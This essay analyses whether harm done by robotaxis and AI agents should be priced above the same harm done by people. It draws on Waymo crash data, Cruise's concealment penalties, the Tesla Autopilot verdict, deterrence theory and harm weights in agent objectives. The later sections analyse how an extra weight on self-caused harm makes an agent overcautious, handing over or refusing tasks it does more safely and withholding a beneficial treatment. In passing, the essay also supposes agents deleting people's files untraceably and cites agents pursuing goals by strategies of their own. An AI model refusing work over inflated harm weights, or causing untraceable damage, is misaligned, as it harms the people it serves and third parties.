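Waymo must have passed 275 million miles within days of the June update, since its cars drive about 4 million miles a week. But the calculation holds only if there were no deaths, and any of Waymo's three crashes with "serious injury or worse" may have been fatal. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) also reports a death after the period covered by the update. In August, a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A comparison with the human rate has to include such a crash even if the Waymo could not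 have avoided it, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

The next table extends the calculation to records with some fatal crashes. The last column uses a local benchmark from Teoh and colleagues' data, which include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as Waymo's other comparisons do.

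| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed with the national rate | Miles needed with the local rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the local rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's fatal crash rate would be lower by a statistically significant margin if at most one of its three serious crashes was fatal, but not if two or three were. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report a statistically significant result for deaths.

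Even if nobody dies, showing that robotaxis meet the Tianjin threshold, a ratio of 4, would take four times as many miles as showing a ratio of 1. That is about 540 million miles using the local death rate, or 1.1 billion using the national one. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach the first total in late 2027 and the second in mid-2030.

Koopman expected the basic comparison to take about 20 years and called Waymo's claim to be saving lives "hype". He was writing when Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week, and he assumed it would stay that size. The fleet now needs about a year and a half to drive his 300 million miles. But he also warned that the calculation assumes no software update introduces a new fatal defect, and that remains true however many miles the cars drive.

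Reconstructions of past crashes can give an answer sooner. Waymo simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a lower death rate plausible, but they come from the company's own simulations. Because those simulations cover only crashes that human drivers caused, they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

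### Acceptance by riders, the public and regulators

Many people have clearly accepted the risk of riding in a robotaxi. Waymo provided 50,000 rides a week when Koopman made his calculation. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026) reports that the leading robotaxi company provided over 400,000 a week by April 2026, and by November Waymo claimed more than half a million.

Surveys show much less change. The American Automobile Association found in late 2017 that 63% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In its 2025 survey, about six in ten drivers were afraid, and only 13% said they would trust the car. These results are consistent with the ridership figures, because even if every ride had a different passenger, half a million people would be a small minority in metropolitan areas with tens of millions of residents.

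The surveys are hard to reconcile with the thresholds that people state in advance. Shariff and colleagues' first study suggests that about 70% of people like its typical respondent would ride in a car that was 75% safer than the average driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, yet most drivers are still afraid of self-driving cars. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap is what one would expect if many people don't know Waymo's record or don't believe it. In the earlier formula, either reason corresponds to a distrust factor (m) above 1, not to a harm weight.

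People's choice to ride in robotaxis is also weak evidence about the price of harm to others, because pedestrians who share the street with the cars have not chosen to accept the risk.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the US association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Koopman expects society to keep judging robotaxis one incident at a time, whatever the statistics show. He is surely right about the politics, and some of these judgments are reasonable. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that people want a careful and competent driver, so a car that drives recklessly falls short of that standard even if, by luck, it hits no one.

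In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The cars may still use other streets.

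Even if the ban was a refusal of safer cars, we can't work out the weight it implies, because that depends on the cars' safety ratio on freeways, and Waymo's published comparisons cover only surface streets. The department could also have made the same decision with w = 1. The ban followed similar incidents in May and a fix that apparently hadn't worked. A person who kept driving into construction zones could lose their licence, and Waymo's cars all have, in effect, the same driver.

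### Cruise and the cost of concealment

Fines and damages look more like prices, because companies pay them. Cruise paid several after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement. It also paid about $2.1 million in penalties, all over what it had told officials: $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report that left out the dragging. These penalties did not put a price on the injury, and a taxi company that hid the same facts about a human driver could also be punished.

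Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. California suspended them three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Driverless service stopped that month, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. Those losses can't be attributed to one injury, because nobody can say how much came from the crash, the concealment or the business's other problems.

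The settlement at least paid for the harm. At the time, California required drivers to carry only $15,000 of insurance per injured person, so a victim of an ordinary driver might have received a few hundred times less. The difference is mostly due to how much money the victim can collect from each defendant. In Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment, where one company owned both the self-driving taxi and the human-driven one, the judges' average award was only 1.29 times as high for the self-driving taxi.

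Settlements also include money paid to avoid a trial, and Cruise had good reason to keep a jury from seeing the video of its car dragging a woman. The driver who hit her first was also at fault, so we can't tell from the settlement how much of her injury Cruise was paying for.

### The verdict against Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury set damages for a crash that involved driver assistance, not a self-driving car. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo in 2019 with the company's Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

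The jury set compensation for both victims at $129 million and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It then ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

| Part of the verdict | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compensation assigned to McGee | $86 million | Harm to the victims |
| Share of compensation assigned to Tesla | $43 million | Harm to the victims |
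| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million | Tesla's conduct |

McGee had already settled with the victims, so he didn't have to pay the first amount. The jury valued the harm once and then divided it according to responsibility, so each percentage point of fault came to $1.29 million for both McGee and Tesla. The compensation therefore includes no separate premium for harm caused by a machine. Jurors may have set the total higher because a machine was involved, or assigned Tesla too much of the fault, but one verdict isn't enough to tell.

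Tesla's total bill of $243 million is 5.7 times its share of the compensation because it includes $200 million in punitive damages. Those punish misconduct, so the ratio isn't a harm weight. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and withheld crash data. Tesla denied wrongdoing, blamed McGee and said it would appeal. The jury didn't divide the punitive damages among these accusations, so nobody can tell how much was for misleading marketing.

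Large verdicts also follow crashes of human-driven vehicles when a company can pay. In 2018, a Texas jury awarded about $90 million against the trucking company Werner after a pickup lost control on an icy motorway and slid into the path of one of its trucks. One child died and another was paralysed. The victims' lawyers accused the truck's driver of going too fast for the ice. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the award in 2025, finding that the pickup's loss of control was the sole legal cause of the injuries.

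To estimate w from real payments, researchers would need many cases in which companies of similar wealth caused similar injuries, some with human drivers and some with self-driving cars. They would have to count compensation separately from punishment and include the cases that settled. Serious robotaxi crashes are so rare, and so many settlements are confidential, that collecting such a sample will take years.

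## Arguments for and against charging more for machine harm

A complete record of verdicts and settlements would show how much people charge for harm done by machines, but not whether they should charge more than for the same harm done by a person. That is a moral question, and the simplest argument against a premium is that the victim suffers the same harm either way. A pedestrian who loses a leg needs the same surgery and misses the same months of work whether a drunk driver or a software fault caused the crash.

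Giving more weight to deaths caused by self-driving cars means giving relatively less to deaths caused by human drivers. With a harm weight (w) of 4.5, a person killed by a human driver counts for 22% as much as a person killed by a self-driving car. A regulator who keeps safer cars off the road because of this weighting would have to explain to the families of people killed by human drivers why their relatives counted for so much less.

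### The case for equal weight

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, take the idea of giving equal weight to harm by machines and by human drivers further than most regulators would. They argue that selling self-driving cars is unethical while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. They also argue that once the cars are safer for third parties, driving yourself should be illegal, because it puts other people at extra risk for no good reason. In their view, laws against drunk driving show that the public resents risks that aren't necessary for getting around.

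They don't mention a harm weight, but their argument works only if w is 1, because both verdicts reverse when the car and the driver are equally dangerous (k = 1). With a weight of 4.5, people could keep driving until the cars were 4.5 times as safe, even while endangering others more than the cars would.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to settle the matter before legislators do. An injured cyclist could sue a driver who had switched off a safer automated system, or the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel. American courts often judge a product's design by a risk-utility test, which weighs its dangers against its usefulness. The option to drive by hand would eventually fail that test.

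They also raise an objection to their own view. A few reckless drivers cause most deaths, so a car can be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose one driver in ten crashes at 5.5 times the average rate and the other nine at half the average rate. A car that is 10% safer than average is then 1.8 times as dangerous as the careful majority. If everyone switched, nine people in ten would be in cars that crash more often than they did as drivers, and the benefit would come from the reckless tenth no longer driving. A utilitarian would accept this because it reduces total harm. A Kantian, who thinks nobody should serve merely as a means to other people's benefit, might wait until the car was as safe as the careful majority (k = 2 in this example) or even the best driver.

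Sparrow and Howard reply that engineers who can beat the average driver will soon beat the best one, and that governments have to think about totals. Waymo's injury ratio of 5.6 somewhat supports their first point.

The objection is about protecting careful drivers who switch to the car, but pedestrians can't choose who drives towards them. If self-driving cars replaced human drivers at random, a pedestrian's risk in the example would fall by 10%. If only careful drivers bought the cars, the pedestrian's risk from those buyers would rise by 80%. A regulator who counts all deaths equally could therefore refuse a car that is slightly safer than average if its buyers are likely to be careful drivers.

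### People who never agreed to the risk

Sparrow and Howard write that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. However, pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so if the lack of consent makes a pedestrian's death worse than a passenger's, it does so whether a human or a machine is driving.

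Let u be the number of occupant deaths that count as much as one pedestrian death. In an earlier example, human drivers killed 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians, while a self-driving fleet killed 10 occupants and 30 pedestrians. The fleet does more harm if

10 + 30u > 80 + 20u, and therefore u > 7.

A regulator who weighted harm to bystanders more than seven times as heavily as harm to occupants could reject this fleet without treating harm by machines as worse than harm by humans. The same regulator should favor Waymo, whose cars have an especially good safety record with pedestrians.

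A better version of the consent argument is that most adults who might be hit by a human driver also drive, so they impose on others roughly the kind of risk they accept. By contrast, a robotaxi company imposes risk and collects the fares, while a pedestrian who never rides may get nothing in return. But a taxi company with human drivers does the same, and if its cars are more dangerous, the pedestrian has a stronger complaint against it.

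The natural remedies are to give people a say over whether the cars may operate or a share of the proceeds, perhaps through a per-mile fee that the city spends on safer crossings. Neither puts a higher value on a death. A fatal crash would be just as bad the day after a city voted to allow robotaxis as the day before.

### When nobody is to blame

Some philosophers worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms caused by AI for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio distinguishes these from the older "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding out who in a large organization did what. The European expert group on which he served wanted to prevent cases where nobody takes the blame for an avoidable crash, as well as cases where a scapegoat does, such as a person assigned to supervise the car who has no real chance to intervene. In one simulator study, participants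 had two seconds to take over when the automation failed near a curve, and none regained control.

It is hard to see why a gap in responsibility would make the death itself worse. If it did, being killed by a falling tree, for which nobody is to blame, would be worse than being murdered, but most people think murder is worse.

When nobody answers for a death, the bereaved family may get no explanation, no compensation and no assurance that anyone will fix the fault. These losses are additional to the death itself, and the law can address them directly. The expert group recommended a duty to explain what the car did and a fair system for compensating victims. A family that received an explanation and fair compensation would have little more to complain about than a family bereaved by a human driver, and might well be better off than the family of a hit-and-run victim.

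Robotaxis may not leave much of a gap in responsibility. Sparrow and Howard point out that all cars with the same software effectively have the same driver, and they hold the engineering team behind it ethically responsible for every crash. The company can also lose its permit, and it has money to pay for the harm.

Responsibility for harm could be harder to assign when AI agents act online. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that the law has treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as legal persons, but always through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can now make payments or publish material without a person approving each step, and sometimes no responsible human can be identified. She concludes that making the agent a legal person would not solve the problem, which is how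 to enforce the law.

### One fault in every car

Robotaxis that share software can all fail at once. A mild case occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. According to Noema, traffic signals failed across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation, and the staff couldn't keep up with the requests. Cars stood still in clusters with their hazard lights on, though nobody was hurt. Others got through, and by Waymo's count its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions.

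Two hypothetical fleets, each killing an average of 40 people a year, illustrate how a shared fault affects the price of harm. In one, the deaths happen in separate crashes. The other kills nobody in most years but has a 4% chance each year of a shared fault that kills 1,000. If deaths caused by machines and by humans count equally, and only the expected number matters, both fleets are better than human drivers who kill 100 people a year.

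Many people would still prefer the first fleet. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, and a city that depends on the cars would also lose much of its transport. Suppose a regulator allows for this by counting a disaster that kills n people as n^1.2 separate deaths. A disaster that kills 1,000 people then counts as about 4,000 deaths, or about 160 a year at a 4% annual chance, so the second fleet fails the comparison with human drivers and the first one passes. The extra weight depends on the size of the disaster and would apply equally if a faulty brake part killed 1,000 people in cars with human drivers.

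A premium on every machine-caused death would miss this target. It would charge 4.5 times as much for a single misjudged turn, which affects nobody else, and nothing extra for the brake part. Rules about software releases would target it more precisely. If the company sent each update to 1% of its cars first and found the fault there, the disaster would kill about 10 people instead of 1,000.

A company may also be unable to pay for a large disaster. At the US government's figure of $14.2 million per death, 1,000 deaths come to $14.2 billion. A company worth $5 billion could pay at most 35% of that before going bankrupt, so it has too little reason to worry about the rest. A regulator could require it to carry more insurance.

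### Doubtful claims and cheap improvements

Companies may also exaggerate how safe their cars are, or not know. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, repeats a warning that nobody may ever be able to prove how safe the cars are, so regulation will have to adapt as the technology develops. Shariff and colleagues criticize a popular promise that self-driving cars will prevent 94% of deaths. The figure comes from the share of fatal crashes that investigators trace to human error, and the promise assumes that the software will prevent all of those crashes and cause none of its own. A 94% reduction is a safety ratio of nearly 17. If new kinds of crash killed 10 people for every 100 whom human drivers now kill, the ratio would be about 6.

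The sensible response is to discount the claim. Suppose a company says its cars are five times as safe as human drivers. A regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true and a 20% chance that the cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers. For every 100 deaths that human drivers would cause, the regulator should expect the cars to cause

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 56 deaths.

The safety ratio to use in the decision is therefore about 1.8, not 5. Most of the drop comes from the small chance that the car is very unsafe, so the regulator may want a trial with a few hundred cars before allowing thousands. If the trial removes that doubt, the ratio returns to 5.

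If the regulator also applied a weight of 4.5 because surveys seem to support it, the 56 deaths would count as 252 and the cars would fail. But some of the 4.5 probably reflects the public's distrust of safety claims (k = w × m), so the regulator would be penalizing the cars twice for the same doubt. The discount should also differ between companies, since a new company may have only simulations as evidence.

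Another argument for a stricter standard is that manufacturers can improve safety more cheaply than millions of drivers can. Sparrow and Howard expect manufacturers to know far more about the risks than car owners do, because the cars record so much data. One software fix can also improve every car.

To see what this justifies, imagine that each halving of deaths costs the same amount, so that making traffic k times as safe costs A × ln(k) a year. If human drivers would otherwise kill 100 people, and D is the value of preventing one death, the total cost of safety measures and deaths is

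A × ln(k) + 100D/k, which is lowest at k = 100D/A.

Suppose D is $14.2 million and each halving of deaths costs a car manufacturer about $197 million a year. Then A is $284 million and the best ratio is 5. If halving deaths by training human drivers costs about $980 million, A is $1.42 billion and the best ratio is 1, so no extra training is worth its cost. The same value of life therefore justifies requiring machines to be five times as safe as human drivers, without any premium on machine harm. Weighting machine harm by 4.5 would raise the best ratio for the machine to 22.5.

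These costs are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It also doesn't justify banning a car that has reached only k = 2 on the way to 5. Such a car already halves deaths, and a regulator can let it operate while requiring the manufacturer to make any further improvement worth its cost.

### Charging for harm that goes unpunished

There is one respectable argument for charging a company several times the harm it causes. It comes from the economics of deterrence and goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. In its modern form, a company spends c on safety, and the expected harm H(c) falls as c rises. Society wants the total, c + H(c), to be as low as possible. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will want to minimize the same total. But if it pays for only a fraction q of the harm, it minimizes c + q × H(c) and spends too little on safety. The solution is to divide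 each charge by q:

c + q × H(c)/q = c + H(c).

Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive damages* (1998) concludes that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the multiplier principle and gives the example of a violation with a 25% chance of punishment, for which the ideal penalty is four times the harm.

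A multiplier of 4.5 would be right if companies paid for about 22% of the harm they caused. The table shows the result for a company whose cars kill nine people.

| Deaths the company pays for | Charge per death | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| All 9 | $14.2 million | $127.8 million |
| 2 of 9 | $14.2 million | $28.4 million |
| 2 of 9 | $63.9 million | $127.8 million |
| All 9 | $63.9 million | $575.1 million |

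In the third row, the company pays $63.9 million per death, the same figure that a harm weight of 4.5 produced earlier. Here, though, each death is still valued at $14.2 million, and the higher charge makes up for the seven deaths the company doesn't pay for. In the last row, the company pays the higher rate for every death, so its bill is 4.5 times the harm, and it might withdraw cars that save lives.

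Robotaxi companies are unlikely to escape 78% of their liability. Their cars record what happens, whereas many human drivers have little insurance or don't report their crashes. The multiplier principle therefore seems to justify charging human drivers more than robotaxi companies.

Charging only the companies in full can even work like a premium. Over a distance in which human drivers cause h deaths, they pay for a fraction q₁ of the harm, or q₁ × h × D. A robotaxi company pays for a fraction q₂, or q₂ × (h/k) × D. The company's bill is smaller only if

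k > q₂/q₁.

If human drivers and their insurers pay for a quarter of the harm they cause, and a self-driving car company pays for all the harm its cars cause, the company's liability is higher until its cars are four times as safe as human drivers. The difference arises because human drivers are undercharged, not because anyone considers a death caused by a machine worse. The best correction is to make human drivers carry more insurance.

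Some cases justify charging a company more than the harm it caused. Cruise gave the government a false report that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If companies can usually hide serious harm without being caught, the penalty when they are caught should be several times the harm. This multiplier should apply only to harm a company conceals, so that companies have a reason to report harm.

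Calandrillo (2012) would impose extra damages even on companies that escaped liability by luck and did nothing outrageous. He also warns against enormous awards based only on how offensive the conduct was. The verdict against Tesla was 5.7 times the company's share of the compensation. By his reasoning, that is the right amount to deter harm only if Tesla usually pays for about 18% of the harm it causes.

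Legal defences can also lower q. A developer might argue that the harm was unforeseeable because the software caused it in such a strange way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and AI agents, rejects this reasoning. If courts accepted it, developers would avoid paying for the failures that are hardest for anyone else to anticipate. Disallowing this defence would raise q and reduce the need for a multiplier.

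### Whether public attitudes should set the rate

Even if none of these arguments justifies a premium, the public might still want one, and in a democracy that preference deserves some weight. Shariff and colleagues tell policymakers to resist the public's more irrational biases, but add that policymakers need to understand those biases to write rules people will accept. Liu and colleagues reject a purely utilitarian threshold and think regulators should take account of what the public will tolerate.

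The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone who demands a very safe car because they think they are one of the best drivers in the country has probably made a factual mistake, and a regulator who uses the crash records instead isn't being disrespectful. But the demand that pedestrians be as safe as passengers is a value judgment, which crash records can't refute.

The belief that machine-caused deaths are worse could be a considered value or a mistake. One test is whether people still hold it after comparing human and machine drivers, hearing the real crash rates and considering the extra deaths that charging more for machine harm would cause. No published survey of how much extra safety people want seems to have included all three steps.

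People also want different things as citizens and as customers. Krügel describes six studies by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan from 2016, in which a self-driving car could save a group of pedestrians by swerving and killing its own passenger. Participants generally thought that the car should sacrifice the passenger if that saved more people, and they wanted others to use such cars. But they preferred a car for themselves that always protected its passengers, so a regulator who promised to follow public opinion would have to choose between the two preferences.

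Krügel also reports two opposing philosophical points. First, surveys can uncover preferences that no decent policy could respect, such as racist ones, so popularity is not enough to justify a policy. Second, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that how the cars should behave is a political question, which calls for solutions that people with different moral views can accept. This second point gives the public a strong claim to decide whether and where the cars may drive. It gives much weaker support to a rule that counts some victims' deaths less than others', because the people who would die under that rule also have a claim.

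Some of the extra anger comes from a sense of betrayal, which is partly reasonable. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants awarded punitive damages more often and in larger amounts when a fire was caused by a smoke alarm than when it was caused by a refrigerator. The alarm was supposed to protect people. A car company that promises near-perfect safety to win customers may deserve a similar penalty when its cars kill. But that penalty is for the false promise, so a company that made modest, accurate claims shouldn't pay it.

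Fear is also a harm, even when it is mistaken, and a regulator could count it. But it would have to be enormous to justify a weight of 4.5. If a fleet kills 40 people a year, the extra weight adds 3.5 × $14.2 million × 40, or about $2 billion a year. A region where human drivers kill 100 people a year has roughly 900,000 residents at the US death rate, so that is about $2,200 per resident. Most residents seem unlikely to pay that much every year to avoid the thought of machines killing people, when the alternative is that human drivers kill more.

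Fear of self-driving cars may also fade, and a legal premium based on that fear might outlast it. Schneier thinks that the different treatment of deaths caused by human and computer drivers is likely to change. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin writes in his Noema essay that medicine spent 30 years learning that being safe and feeling safe are separate problems. A company can try to make people feel safer by explaining crashes quickly and openly.

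### Stricter rules for AI agents

Under traffic law, fault mostly depends on whether a driver was careful, and a machine can fail that test as easily as a person. In other areas of law, fault depends on what the person intended, which is an awkward test for software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that companies could escape liability altogether if the law requires an intention that their programs don't have.

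They propose that courts either presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already applies negligence, strict liability or the very high duty of care that a financial trustee owes a client, they would apply the same rule to AI. In general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a machine. They also want AI companies to bear the costs of the risks those companies impose on society.

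This amounts to equal treatment for car crashes, but it makes the rules on defamation stricter for AI. Under American law, a public figure who sues a person for a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin would make the designers of a language model liable if they were merely careless in building it, for example by failing to test it properly or filter its output. The same false accusation could then lead to damages if a model produced it but not if a journalist did.

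The damage to the victim's reputation is the same in both cases, so the stricter rule doesn't require a harm weight above 1. Courts go easier on the journalist because the fear of being sued might keep people from saying true and valuable things. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so their proposal would not extend this leniency to software.

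Drivers get a similar discount. Santoni de Sio notes that speed limiters and devices that stop drunk people from starting a car could save many lives, but governments seldom require them, mainly out of concern for drivers' freedom. Self-driving cars may seem to face a premium partly because they don't get this discount, since people don't think software has a right to speed. Human drivers may not deserve the discount, though. John Stuart Mill, whom Santoni de Sio cites, thought the state could limit people's freedom when they used it to harm others.

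AI can be silenced through the companies behind it, despite the claim that it can't. A developer that faces lawsuits over false statements about politicians might also block true ones, depriving readers of useful information. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the lie. That is true, but it doesn't address the loss of true statements. The duty of reasonable care they propose at least limits this problem, since a developer that has taken sensible precautions isn't liable for every error.

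Their other premise, that AI programs lack intentions, was explicitly about the programs of 2024. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing a goal and developed strategies of their own. Gervais and Nay suggest a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, and think the law can do this without making the AI a legal person. An intention could justify a harsher penalty, as it does for people, but it wouldn't make the victim's injury worse.

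In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They worry about agents that can do anything a skilled person can do on a computer, including things that would be illegal if a person did them. If such agents must follow the laws that already bind people, victims have the same protection whether a person or a machine harms them.

The strongest reason to charge more for harm done by AI agents is that so much of it could go unpunished. A robotaxi that hits someone can be identified at the scene, but a person whose files an agent has deleted may never learn which agent did it or who was running it. If only one victim in ten can trace the damage, the operator should pay ten times the loss in each traced case. An operator that expects to pay this has good reason to build an agent that counts every victim's loss once and in full,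 including those that will never be traced.

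## What a stricter rate would do inside an AI agent's objective

To count harm to other people at all, an AI agent needs a rate at which to trade it against its own task. In the simplest version, the agent chooses the action with the highest score, where

score = R − λ × H.

R is the reward for the task, H is the harm that the action would do to others, and λ is the exchange rate, or how much task reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of harm. If λₕ is the rate we expect of a careful person doing the same job, a stricter rate for machines means

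λ = w × λₕ.

The agent follows the same rate as the person at w = 1, and the rate that the Tianjin survey seems to imply at w = 4.5. Developers of today's agents rarely write down a formula like this, but an agent that will give up part of its task to spare other people harm, and no more than that, behaves as if it had some λ.

### Two choices at the human rate and at 4.5 times that rate

Suppose λₕ is 1, so a careful person gives up one unit of reward to avoid one unit of harm. A task is worth 10 units of reward and causes 2 units of harm if the agent does it, or 5 if the agent hands it to a person. The agent applies the extra weight only to harm it does itself.

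| | Agent does the task | Person does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | 2 | 5 |
| Score at w = 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Score at w = 4.5 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

With equal weights the agent does the task. With a weight of 4.5 it hands the task over, and harm rises by 3.

The reward of 10 makes no difference, because someone does the task either way. The agent keeps the task only if 2w is less than 5, so w must be below 2.5, which is the agent's safety ratio (k) on this task. In general, the agent hands over every task on which k is below w. An agent with w = 4.5 would hand over tasks it does four times as safely as a person.

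The weight can also stop an agent from preventing harm. Suppose an agent could cause 1 unit of harm to prevent 4 units that other people are about to cause. At w = 1, acting scores −1 and standing by scores −4, so the agent acts. At w = 4.5, acting scores −4.5 and standing by still scores −4, so the agent stands by, and total harm is again 3 units higher.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example with the same structure. A disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. One treatment cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, it saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived, so 20 die instead of 50. An agent that counts each death it causes as 4.5 deaths weighs the 40 lives saved against 45 deaths, so it withholds the treatment and 30 more people die.

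Richens and colleagues instead compare the harsher treatment with a gentler one that also leaves 20 dead out of 100 but kills nobody who would have lived without it. They argue that doctors rightly prefer the gentler treatment. Their formula subtracts λ × harm from a score that already counts every death once, so λ is the extra weight on harm and w equals 1 + λ. Because the two treatments are equally effective, any λ above zero makes the agent choose the gentler one. A λ of 4.5 makes it refuse the harsher treatment even when the alternative is no treatment.

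Both invented examples go wrong because the agent puts the extra weight only on harm it causes. If it put a weight of 4.5 on all harm, whoever caused it, handing over the task would score 10 − 22.5 = −12.5, and the agent would do the task itself. Standing by would score −18 and intervening −4.5, so the agent would also prevent the larger harm. A developer who thinks agents care too much about their tasks can therefore raise λ for all harm without these perverse results.

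The stricter rate can still make the agent too cautious by the standard we apply to a careful person. Suppose no person is available, and the agent could do the task more slowly, with a reward of 8 and 1 unit of harm. At λ = 1 it works fast, and at λ = 4.5 it works slowly, giving up 2 units of reward to avoid 1 unit of harm.

Many people would want the agent to stand by in the second example because they think nobody should hurt one person to spare four others. If a careful person should follow that rule, the human standard already includes it, and an agent held to that standard would follow it without a premium. A developer may also doubt the agent's forecasts. If the agent predicts 4 units of harm and such predictions come true one time in five, it should expect to prevent only 0.8 units, which doesn't justify causing 1 even with equal weights.

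### Considerate reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, added other people's interests to the reward. Their agent maximizes

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the future reward that others can expect),

where the training program adds the second part when the agent finishes. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₁ at 1, α₂ does the work of λ, because the agent will give up as much as α₂ units of its own reward to spare others a loss of one unit (ignoring any discount for the future).

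In one experiment, the agent cooks in a shared kitchen and loses one point for every step it takes. When its objective gives no weight to others, it leaves the fridge open and the food spoils, so the next cook can't make a salad. When both coefficients are 1, it takes one extra step to close the fridge.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the same work, shows how behaviour depends on the size of the coefficient. In a small simulated workshop, two agents each have to build a box, and both need the only key to the factory.

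| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its own reward | The other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the coefficient α₂ exceeds 1/90 (about 0.011). By waiting, the first agent loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so it waits only if α₂ is above 1. A very small coefficient is therefore enough to get nearly all the benefit, and raising it above 1 only moves an 8-point loss from the second agent to the first.

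Larger coefficients can make the group worse off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose shortest route crosses Alice's garden, which would make her lose 20 points. At α₂ = 1, the agent walks around the garden. At α₂ = 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps Bob, a third party, out. The fence saves Alice 20 points but sends Bob on a longer route, so the three together lose more than 30 points. At α₂ = 4.5, the agent would value Alice's loss at 90 points and would still build the fence, unless the detours subtracted more than 40 points.

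The researchers set these values by hand and did not take any from a survey, a legal standard or the conduct of careful people. To show how behaviour changes, they used 1 in the kitchen, 10 in some of the other illustrations and up to 25 in a test about where to leave a mail-room key. They acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales and that good values may be hard to determine. A developer who wanted a rate 4.5 times as strict as the human rate would first have to find the human rate, which this method doesn't supply.

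The coefficient also differs from a premium on machine harm, because it covers Alice's loss whether the agent or Bob tramples the flowers. In the basic version, an agent that could cause 1 unit of harm to prevent 4 would do so at any positive α₂.

Another version penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off. In one experiment, this agent refuses to move a toy closer to most of the others, who want it nearer, because that would move it further from one of them. It would probably also do nothing in the example with 1 and 4 units, even at α₂ = 1, because it gets no credit for preventing harm. The starting point for measuring harm can therefore matter as much as the coefficient.

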